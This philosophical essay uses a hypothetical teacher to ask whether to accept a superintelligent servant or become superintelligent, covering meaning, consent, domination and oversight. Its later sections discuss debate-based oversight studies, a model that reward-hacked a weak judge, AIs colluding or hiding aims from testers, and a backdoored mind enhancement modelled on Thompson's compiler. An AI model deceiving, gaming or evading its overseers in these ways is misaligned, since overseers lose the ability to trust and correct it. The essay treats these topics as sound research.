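Lyreskog and McKeown think a person can rationally decline a transformative enhancement even if she can't rationally accept it. She knows her present life and how she values it, so she knows what to expect if she keeps it. This would give Ines a strong reason to refuse if refusing let her keep her present life.

However, the first offer, being served, would also be an unfamiliar life, because nobody has spent centuries in a superintelligence's care. She can imagine the first few years by thinking of a long holiday, but she can't know what it is like to be 300 and never to have needed anyone's help except the AI's. She may also come to want different things and consent to kinds of help she would now refuse. If so, service is a transformative experience too, and she can't choose between the offers based on a desire for discovery, since she would discover something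 either way.

The earlier calculation assumed that she would always rate her human life at 10. Suppose instead that after two centuries of being served she loves it and rates it at 18. Staying is then worth 18 − 8*w*, and changing is better only if *w* is below 0.25. If she has grown bored and rates it at 3, staying is worth 3 + 7*w*, and changing is better if *w* is below about 0.74. The right choice may therefore depend as much on how she will feel about her familiar human life as on how the superintelligence will feel about its own.

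Being served still requires her to take less on trust than becoming superintelligent does. If she stays human, she will have a human brain and can compare her experience with other people's. She can also choose to become superintelligent later, whereas a superintelligence might never want to become a schoolteacher again. This gives her a good reason to begin with service and postpone the larger change. But after a century of having everything done for her, she may have lost the curiosity that made becoming superintelligent tempting.

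## Whether purpose survives when nothing requires effort

Ines has taught for thirty years, partly because she enjoys it and partly because somebody had to. In her world, an AI can now teach anything better than she can, so nobody needs her to do it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give people's lives meaning if nothing they did was needed.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

The book supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well and reach technological maturity, meaning they have nearly every useful technology that is physically possible. People could then become redundant in two ways. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. In deep redundancy, nobody needs human effort for anything practical, including leisure, learning and self-improvement.

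According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation could solve it, and he gives historical examples of such cultures. According to a review on the forum site GreaterWrong, he also points out that children and retired people already live without jobs and nobody thinks they have failed. Ines, for example, could retire, learn Italian and take up running.

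Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reasons for exercising and studying. Tiny machines could exercise someone's body while they slept, and the AI could edit their brain so that they woke up speaking Italian. They could still run and study, but they wouldn't need to. Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's Minds leave people with nothing important to do. Under deep redundancy, even hobbies would lose part of their point, because people usually practise the piano to get better at it.

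### An ability installed overnight

Becoming superintelligent would hardly be an achievement for Ines, though she might hope to recover a purpose through the greater things she could then do. The AI would give her the new mind in the same way it gave her Italian. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some result, and she measures difficulty by the effort the process takes. Ines would only have to say yes, which takes almost no effort, and the AI would supply the competence.

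Becoming superintelligent wouldn't make her any more needed, either. She might be able to prove theorems that no human could follow, but the AI could already prove them. As long as it stays ahead of her, her larger mind is as redundant as her old one was, so greater intelligence doesn't by itself restore the purpose that being served takes away.

An extreme example is a story in *Deep Utopia*, retold in Astral Codex Ten's review, in which the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees don't know how to benefit something with no preferences, so they add an AI to the heater, which gradually becomes superintelligent. The heater may have gained a wonderful life, though it did nothing to earn it. A character then asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had wanted them to disconnect the AI at the start and let it remain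 a heater.

Ines could refuse ready-made skills. The AI would still have to enlarge her brain, but she could learn to use each new part by studying, so some of her growth would be an achievement. However, she would be working only because she had turned down an easier way, like a climber who walks up Everest when a helicopter could take her to the top.

Bostrom considered a related objection in his earlier essay on becoming posthuman: a capacity might lose its value if someone gets it through technology, as an Olympic gold medal does if the athlete cheated. He replies that medals are a special case, because their value depends on winning by certain means in a fair contest. He thinks posthuman capacities are like health, which people don't usually value less because a doctor cured them. He allows that getting these capacities through great effort might make them even more valuable.

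The comparison with health shows that an unearned mind can be worth having for what it lets someone understand and appreciate. If Ines can hear music that human brains can't follow, hearing it is good however she gained the ability. But someone in perfect health can still have no idea what to do with her day, and Ines would still have to find something worth doing with her mind.

### What would be left

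Bostrom thinks deep redundancy would leave people with five kinds of value. Ines could have some of each without enlarging her mind, and only one of them is a clear reason to enlarge it.

| What remains | Example | What a larger mind adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bliss without side effects | Perhaps nothing, if the AI can increase pleasure without increasing intelligence |
| Rich experience | Great art, or the elegance of a scientific theory | A great deal, because some art and science is beyond human brains |
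| Activity for its own sake | A walk, a game, a cup of tea | Different activities, which may be no better |
| Adopted purposes | Climbing Everest on foot | Harder goals |
| Ties to other people and to tradition | Keeping a promise to a grandmother | Usually nothing, and it may weaken the ties |

A superintelligence could easily supply pleasure. Astral Codex Ten's review of Bostrom imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. The AI could produce a feeling of deep meaning just as easily, so people needn't feel bored or empty. But some will want their lives to be as meaningful as they feel. The review treats the rest of Bostrom's list as a series of answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

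Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could spend her time on art and science. The AI could give her the judgement of a great critic, then a mind that can appreciate works as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Of the options on the list, this makes the best case for growth. Bostrom isn't sure whether the supply of interesting art would last forever, but he notes that simpler pleasures are renewable. A person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. She doesn't need a larger mind to enjoy tea, though she might still enjoy it if she had one. In the earlier essay, Bostrom observes that people who have learned to love Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs and birdsong.

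A stricter person wants a goal she could fail to reach. The AI can design one for her, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose, or other people can provide it. In one of his examples, someone promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb. Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, playing in the World Cup for a community that cares about the result.

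The review also gives reasons to doubt that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter would lift. If people had artificial bodies, the best-built body would win. Competitors could agree on rules about bodies and ask the AI not to reveal its predictions. But they could agree on a fair contest much more easily if they had ordinary human bodies than if anyone could redesign their own mind and body, so sport gives Ines a small reason to stay as she is.

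Ties to others come closest to a real need. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and if Ines's grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, the AI can't do that in Ines's place. Her husband wants to have dinner with her, and he wouldn't accept a substitute, even a wittier one. None of this requires Ines to be superintelligent, and becoming so might make her worse company. Superintelligence could also spoil some traditions. Astral Codex Ten discusses what would become of religion if enhanced people could work out which one was true, since worship might then feel like doing one's taxes.

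The GreaterWrong reviewer complains that Bostrom tries too hard to satisfy the values of present-day Western academics. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which the reviewer considers a stronger answer than his main ones. The reviewer also expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would feel very differently about needing a purpose. Ines might learn over a few centuries to live without one. The AI could remove her wish for one in a minute, but she would have more reason to trust a change that came from experience.

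Hammerton mainly criticizes Bostrom for not saying how to weigh these goods against a loss of meaning. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for the loss, but nobody can tell whether they would without knowing how much each is worth. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would fail this test, but he asks why it isn't enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, which they could do better than anyone can today. Ines loses meaning under either offer on Metz's theory but can have it under either on Bostrom's, although a larger mind would have some advantage because it could appreciate more.

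### Whether games are enough

Most of what Ines could still do for its own sake would be a game as the philosopher Bernard Suits defined it in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because the rules make golf possible. Suits imagined a Utopia in which machines supply everything. A man who wants to build a house there can have one at once, and a man who wants to discover scientific truths can look them all up. They can keep building and investigating only by refusing these shortcuts, so carpentry and science have become games. Ines would also be playing a game if she worked on a theorem without asking the AI for the proof.

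Suits thought a life of games could be ideal. But his book ends with a vision in which people in Utopia decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only playing, and start persuading themselves that their work is necessary.

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argues that games could be worth a great deal because achieving something difficult is good even when the result is trivial, as it is in golf. The value lies in the process. Ines could still achieve something of value this way, though less than a surgeon does. If a surgeon works as hard as a golfer and also saves a patient, her work has the value of the difficulty and the value of the result. In a world without need, only the value of the difficulty would be left.

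Whether a larger mind could get more of this value depends on what makes something difficult. Hurka emphasises complexity, so a chess player who carries out a long plan, in which each step serves the next, achieves more than someone who makes one lucky move. A superintelligence could carry out plans with millions of connected steps, so on this view its games could be far better than Ines's. On Bradford's view, difficulty depends on effort, and a schoolteacher can strain as hard over a crossword as a superintelligence does over a problem no human could state. Becoming superintelligent would then have no clear advantage, unless a larger mind is also capable of greater effort.

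In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher compares two futures that are close to Ines's offers. In one, people merge with technology to keep up with machines. In the other, they leave the important work to machines and devote themselves to games, broadly understood, in which they can still develop skills, friendships and character. Danaher prefers the games, partly because he fears that upgrading people would prolong the competitive pressures that automation could free them from.

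Some people will find a game unsatisfying if the AI is always ready to rescue them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where it would not intervene, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse could die. The Astral Codex Ten review favors this idea most, but asks what should happen if a dying climber regrets her choice and calls for help. A safe word would let her be rescued, but it would also restore the safety she went there to escape. The review adds that people would still have to argue about whether to allow zones without a safe word, so politics might be a source of purpose that Bostrom overlooks.

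### Harder problems beside a greater mind

Ines might still find purpose in the harder problems that Bostrom expects larger minds to take on. Within the human range, he says, people with greater abilities usually have more intellectual projects to choose from, and these can be more meaningful. In *Math 2.0*, a talk from October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao gives a reason to think hard problems won't run out. There are infinitely many mathematical problems, and no limit to how difficult they can be. Chace, another reviewer of *Deep Utopia*, doubts there will ever be a solved world, because every challenge people have met so far has revealed several new ones.

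So Ines could always find something difficult to do, but that doesn't mean anyone would need her to do it. If she is less capable than the AI, it can usually solve whatever she can. Some problems will be hard even for the AI, but she could help with those only if she had nearly caught up with it. Even then, the AI could give itself more hardware or create another mind as able as hers, so it wouldn't need Ines in particular, however large her mind grew.

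Ines might still be the one who solved the problem. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so the world would have had the idea without Darwin, but nobody concludes that Darwin contributed nothing. If Ines reached the AI's level and found a proof before it did, her contribution would be just as real. In mathematics and science, at least, only growth could offer her this. But the AI would have to leave her some of the hard problems. If it holds back so that she can solve them first, she is playing a game again, perhaps without knowing it.

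### Go players after AlphaGo

For ten years, machines have played the board game Go better than professionals do. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making* (Shin et al., 2023) examines what happened to human play afterwards, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used an AI program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

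ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* reports that the quality of human Go play stayed roughly level for 66 years, with the yearly median on the researchers' index moving between about −0.2 and 0.2. It rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also became more inventive. The share of games with a combination of moves nobody had played before rose from 63 percent in 2015 to 88 percent in 2018, according to TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows*. Scientific American adds that new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but became associated with better decisions afterwards.

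Shin and colleagues say only that AI may have caused the improvement, since they had no comparison group of professionals without it. An AI also graded the moves, so a player who memorised the openings it rated highly would score higher without understanding them any better. The results are evidence against the idea that people stop trying as soon as a machine surpasses them. But these players still had human opponents to beat and prize money to win, and the study measured how well they played, which shows little about whether they found playing worthwhile.

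Lee himself retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, there would be something he couldn't defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean association that runs the professional game, so AI may not have been his only reason. If his explanation is right, he lost the chance to be the best, which weaker players never had. Ines is used to not being the best at anything, so she may lose less than a champion would by being served by a superintelligence.

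### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

The change was more sudden for mathematicians. In September 2026, after an OpenAI model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect to ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers by one of its models. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is probably the most famous in mathematics.

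Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected what mathematicians felt in the first days after the October release. Nicholas Williams thought that solving problems was no longer what distinguished a mathematician, which was sad for people who like solving them. Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the AI had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. "Not all at once", he wrote. "Not with such nonchalance." Roman Sauer was stunned to see one of his favourite tricks used in two completely different solutions, and concluded that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what they do.

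Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. "The value they have is the value we have given them", he wrote. If he is right, mathematicians had already adopted some of their purposes by choice, and those purposes worked well until somebody published the solutions. People in a deep utopia could have the same trouble with any goal they set themselves, unless the AI withheld the solutions.

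Calegari (2026) replied in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that famous problems only mark the edge of what people understand, and that solving them opens up new areas to explore. But his own example shows that people may not explore them. In 1983 a mathematician announced the complete classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Most mathematicians then lost interest in the subject, although it still had deep questions, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all. So harder problems may not be enough to keep people going. People also need to care about those problems, and other people's interest seems to help.

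In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) remembered fellow students who could understand new ideas but took much longer than the best ones. Nearly all of them gave up on research, and he thought every mathematician would now learn how they had felt. But those students also had careers to think about, and research posts were scarce, so they may have given up even if they could still enjoy the subject while others far outpaced them. Ines doesn't need a post, so she could carry on slowly for as long as she liked.

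Many mathematicians answered that understanding had always been the point. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want their profession to care less about who proved what first and more about deep understanding, and they don't think people should try to compete with machines at producing theorems. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) acknowledges that some people see this as moving the goalposts, but replies that experts had long given prizes to results that brought new understanding, and that the best-known statement of the view, an essay by William Thurston, dates from 1994.

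The Riemann proof left mathematicians plenty to understand. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which no human has read, and that a version for human readers would run to more than 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that mathematicians want proofs that people can grasp and share. For now, somebody has to turn the code into such a proof. An AI will probably be able to do that too, but people will still have to understand the result for themselves, as Ines would.

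These reactions come from people who chose to write within days or weeks of a shock, and some of them may feel differently in a few years. They also describe a world where much still needs doing. Mathematicians have students to teach and salaries to earn, and AI has overtaken them at one part of their work. They would still need years of study to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Ines could ask the AI to give her that understanding by morning, and nobody yet knows how much a person would miss the years of study.

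## Whether a person can consent to and check a servant far more intelligent than they are

Ines can't assume, as we have from the start, that her AI is trustworthy. Before she spends centuries in its care or lets it rebuild her mind, she has to agree to what it will do, and she would like a way to check that it is doing what she agreed to. Its intelligence makes both harder, because it knows far more than she does about its plans and about her.

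### Agreeing to what one cannot follow

A patient's consent normally counts if someone has told her what the treatment involves, she understands it, she agrees freely, and she can change her mind. Ines could try to meet the same conditions.

If the AI told Ines everything it knew about next year's harvest, she would still be reading when the following year's harvest came in. It therefore has to choose what to tell her, and may leave out something she would have cared about. Patients also receive only some of the relevant information. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the early 2000s that consent can never be fully informed, but that it still protects people from coercion and deceit if they can always ask for more information and can withdraw. Ines could likewise keep asking the AI questions for as long as she liked.

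Understanding is harder. Someone who agrees to a new hip doesn't know how to make one, but she knows what it is like to walk without pain and can weigh that against the risk of infection. Ines can judge many of the AI's projects in the same way. If it proposes rebuilding the town's water supply, she can weigh a week without running water now against cleaner water later. But some plans may mainly affect things she has no concept of, and any explanation she can follow will leave out those effects.

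Her agreement also has to be free, and the AI can predict what she will say. Suppose it wants to move her school to another town. It could describe the plan in ten ways, all of them true and fair, and it knows that she would agree after hearing any of seven and refuse after hearing any of the other three. A head teacher who didn't know this could explain the plan and let her decide, but the AI chooses her answer when it chooses a description. It could pick one at random, warn her that her answer depends on the wording, or act only if she would say yes to all ten. The last rule is the safest, but it would block most plans that a thoughtful person could be unsure about, and the AI would still decide which descriptions were fair.

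An AI should still ask for a person's consent when it already knows her answer and could save time by not asking. A surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree still has to ask, because asking gives the patient the chance to refuse. Over the years, the AI will also shape the wishes of the person it serves. After a century with it, she may want different things, as people do after any transformative choice, but here the AI asking for her consent has helped form the wishes she bases her answer on.

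Ines can easily tell the AI to stop cooking her dinners, but it is harder to withdraw from an AI that runs the farms, hospitals and laboratories. Her neighbours want them to keep running, and eventually nobody may remember how to manage without the AI. Even if she were still allowed to withdraw then, she might not survive it. To make withdrawal possible, some people would have to keep alternatives in working order, such as farms they could run themselves, even if this looked like a waste of time for decades.

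### Why people trust doctors

Patients often consent to things they only partly understand, and few people think they are being duped. Other doctors provide most of their protection. Examiners decide who may practise, colleagues read the notes, a rival may be glad to find a mistake, and a court can call expert witnesses. The patient doesn't need to understand surgery as long as somebody who does is watching the surgeon and has no reason to cover up the surgeon's mistakes.

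Ines would need the equivalent, and only another superintelligence could fully provide it. Two AIs that the same company trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, just as twelve copies of Ines would have made a poor jury. If the AIs could talk privately, they might also agree on what to tell her. The comparison with medicine therefore gives her a reason to want several independent AIs, but in the story she has only one.

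A patient can also judge a surgeon by results. Ines can judge her AI the same way on her knee, her food and her pupils' progress, and fifty good years would be real evidence. They would be weaker evidence about harms that take centuries to appear, and they would not distinguish a good AI from one that was waiting until nobody could do without it.

### A kind master

If the AI asks, explains and stops when told to, but only because it chooses to, the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Ines is still unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission, so freedom must be more than the absence of interference. He calls the master's position domination, which is roughly the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, even if the master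 never uses it.

Others think freedom depends on how likely interference is. In a 2008 essay, the philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could rule them but hates the idea and goes to live in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant takes away hardly any of their freedom, because there is almost no chance he will interfere. An AI with firmly settled values that keeps to a few fixed rules would be much like the giant.

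Pettit seems right that the neighbours lack something, since they could do nothing if the giant changed his mind. But some of what makes domination bad wouldn't apply to Ines. A slave has to flatter even a kind master and watch his moods, but Ines wouldn't have to do either with an AI that can't take offence.

Another reply to Pettit is that a servant who is bound to obey isn't a master. Pettit accepts something close to this. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If the owner asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with the owner but doesn't dominate them, because the friend is following the owner's orders. Ines could bind her AI in the same way, for instance by telling it to give her hints before answers.

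But an AI that looks after people's good can't obey every order. It needs some discretion, which is a power that other people don't fully control. Legal status as a servant is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, mentions the Roman *peculium*, under which a slave with no legal personality could act as more than his master's agent. In P. G. Wodehouse's stories, the valet Jeeves takes orders and wages from his employer and nearly always gets his own way. If the AI shapes what Ines wants, it can follow her orders exactly and still control how she lives.

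On Pettit's view, Ines would have a reason to become more intelligent even if it made her no happier, because she would be less at the AI's mercy if she were closer to its equal. If her husband stayed human, he would then be at the mercy of both Ines and the AI.

### What the ants could ask for

A servant that does only what people ask is also limited by what they can think of. Conitzer tells seven versions of a story about humans who serve ants, each with a different rule about what the humans may do. In the first, the humans do only tasks that ants recognise and never learn about disease.

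| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Whatever earns them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies so that they can spear them |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and go on building bridges |
| Inform the ants, but never act | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
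| Act only in ways that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A divided council decides that some ants should travel at nearly the speed of light |

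Suppose humans served ants. An ant couldn't ask for an antifungal drug, because it has no concept of a fungus. If the humans could do only what ants understand, many ants would die of infections the humans could have treated. But letting the humans do more would leave the ants unable to tell whether they were being treated or fed to anteaters.

The council in the last version is attempting something like Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI work out what people would wish for if they knew more. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what the ants would wish for, since ants that could understand space travel would have to be very different from ants. The council might instead give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be following its own opinion of what is good for them.

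Unlike an ant, Ines knows that there are things she can't conceive of, so she can say, "Protect me from dangers I haven't heard of, and tell me as much as I can follow." An instruction like that would have saved the colonies. But the more general her instruction, the more she relies on the AI to interpret it as she would wish.

Conitzer also considers whether a superintelligence might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then still give useful input after enough study. He isn't confident of this, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. He assumes that the ants can't become cleverer, but the AI has offered Ines that possibility. An ant that became clever enough to understand infection could ask for the drug itself.

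### Checking what one could not have found

Consent would matter less if Ines could check the AI's work, and a weak mind can sometimes check the work of a much stronger one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

She can do even better by asking questions that the AI can't prepare for. Suppose it tells her that two recordings of a song are different, and she can't hear any difference. She tosses a coin out of its sight, plays one recording or the other, and asks which it was. If the AI is bluffing it has to guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. She learns that there is a difference without ever hearing it. (She also has to stop the AI from reading the result of the toss in her face, which may be the hardest part.)

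Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a judge with very limited computing time can use random questions to test claims about any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The test works no matter how clever or dishonest the person answering is.

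In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed getting a similar result from a debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. Ines asks each for the value halfway through. If the values differ, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. She keeps halving the part that contains the mistake, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left, which she can check by hand without following the whole calculation.

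Most of what a person wants to know isn't a matter of calculation. A dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this problem, but their proofs depend on assumptions that an argument about the good life may not satisfy.

### Debates with weaker judges

Methods that let a weaker judge evaluate a more capable system are called scalable oversight, and researchers have begun to test one of them, debate, on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated details of ten little-known developments in science and technology, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The human judges, about half of whom started with a false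 belief about the subject, picked the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Other judges heard from a single adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent.

The debate group happened to start below chance, so some of its gain may be a return to the average, and 57.6 percent still isn't much better than chance. When the researchers combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose to 65.3 percent. The result for the single adviser should worry Ines more, because she has only one. Hers is honest, but on average these judges got no better at finding the truth by listening to a single adviser.

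When the judges were weaker AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but cut that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Weaker models judged stronger ones' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judges did less checking of their own after hearing from the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense for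 people too. A second AI would help Ines if it pointed to a mistake she could look at, and much less if she just took its word over the first one's.

These judges faced opponents that hadn't trained against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained using the correct answers. But without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long replies. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also leaves less room to explain a difficult point.

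All these judges were much closer in ability to the debaters than Ines is to her AI. In a 2025 study cited by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### A sign error and a missing zero

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer check every step. Fatigue doesn't affect the check, and neither does how impressive a proof seems. Lean's creator explains in a talk (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*) that a mistake elsewhere in the software can't make a false proof pass, because acceptance depends on a small core program and other people can check the exported proofs independently.

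OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that ruined its argument and that the other two depended on it. Such an error is easy to make and miss, but a proof that contains one cannot pass Lean's check.

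Lean can't check whether people have given it the right theorem. Xena gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for powers of three or more. A short piece of code appears to state that no natural numbers satisfy the equation, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would accept no proof of it. A mistake that turned a hard theorem into an easy one would be worse, because the AI could then prove the easy one. In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in the October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean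 code might have assumed that the computer had checked everything.

People can often check a theorem's statement even when they cannot read its proof. Even with the slip about zero corrected, Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a few lines to state in Lean, while the formal proof that Anthropic produced runs to 13 million lines. The classification of the finite simple groups also now has a Lean proof, but its statement is harder to check because it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the definitions of exceptional groups such as the Monster, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups' definitions carefully.

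### Goals that nobody can write down

Nobody can write "Ines has a good life" in Lean. If she tried, she would probably leave something out, as the code for Fermat's theorem left out the exception for zero. A superintelligence might find the gap before she did. She could still check some things exactly, such as whether a bridge can carry a given load or whether her medicine contains what the label lists. She also wants to know whether the AI cares about her or only behaves as if it does, but she can't state that question formally, so no formal proof can settle it.

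AI companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. It acknowledges, among other limits to its case, that the models may be better at hiding their abilities than the company believes, and may notice more often when someone is testing them. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own AI.

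In October, three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They didn't think the company's evidence could confidently rule out bad aims, and they weren't sure that its methods would detect a higher risk. Ines can't use their main reason for reassurance, because her AI is capable of almost anything.

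They also worked from the company's report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic used a similar right a few weeks later, when METR had much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can still learn what METR concluded, but other experts can't fully check its reasons.

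More openness wouldn't be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on the tests. Ines would have the same trouble interpreting fifty years of good behaviour from her AI. Looking inside it to see what it was aiming at might help, but she would need a reliable way of reading a mind much larger than her own.

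### Growing in order to check

If Ines is too weak a judge of the AI, she could enhance her own mind. Oversight gets worse as the gap in intelligence widens, so even moderate enhancement should help. She might not have to match the AI, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A better memory and a longer attention span would let her follow debates that are now too hard for her, and she might catch evasive answers she now misses.

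If a person has her mind enhanced so that she can check the AI, the AI would be the one enhancing it. She wouldn't need the new ability if the AI were trustworthy. An untrustworthy AI can give her a mind that finds every mistake except the ones it is hiding, and she would feel clear-sighted all the same.

The computer scientist Ken Thompson described the same trap in a 1984 lecture. Programmers write code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson showed how to build a compiler that secretly added a back door to the login program. The compiler also added this trick to any new version of itself, so nobody could find it by reading the code of the login program or the compiler. He concluded that people can't trust code they didn't create entirely themselves. Ines would be worse off, because she would be using the altered product to look for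 the alteration.

Programmers later found a partial defence, which is to build the same compiler using a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. A back door would show up as a difference unless both compilers contained it. Ines could similarly ask an independent AI to inspect each enhancement before she accepted it. But a difference would be much weaker evidence of tampering in her case, because two good ways of enlarging a brain may look nothing alike, whereas two correct builds of a compiler can match exactly. She would also be relying on the second AI to be honest, or at least not to have colluded with the first.

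People who haven't changed could test her too. Suppose her old colleagues plant 100 mistakes in the AI's work, half of them harmless and half of which would give the AI more influence if nobody noticed. The enhanced Ines finds 45 of the 50 harmless mistakes but only 20 of the 50 that would help the AI. Her colleagues would have good reason to distrust her new mind, even though they couldn't have found most of the mistakes themselves. But if the AI had expected the test, it could have built her to pass it and to fail only when the stakes were real.

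The safest time to enhance human intelligence would be before superintelligence exists, while people can still check the tools they use. As their judgment improved, they could oversee slightly better AI at each step. That would require brain science to advance faster than AI, and so far the opposite has happened. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while AI already proves theorems that people can't.

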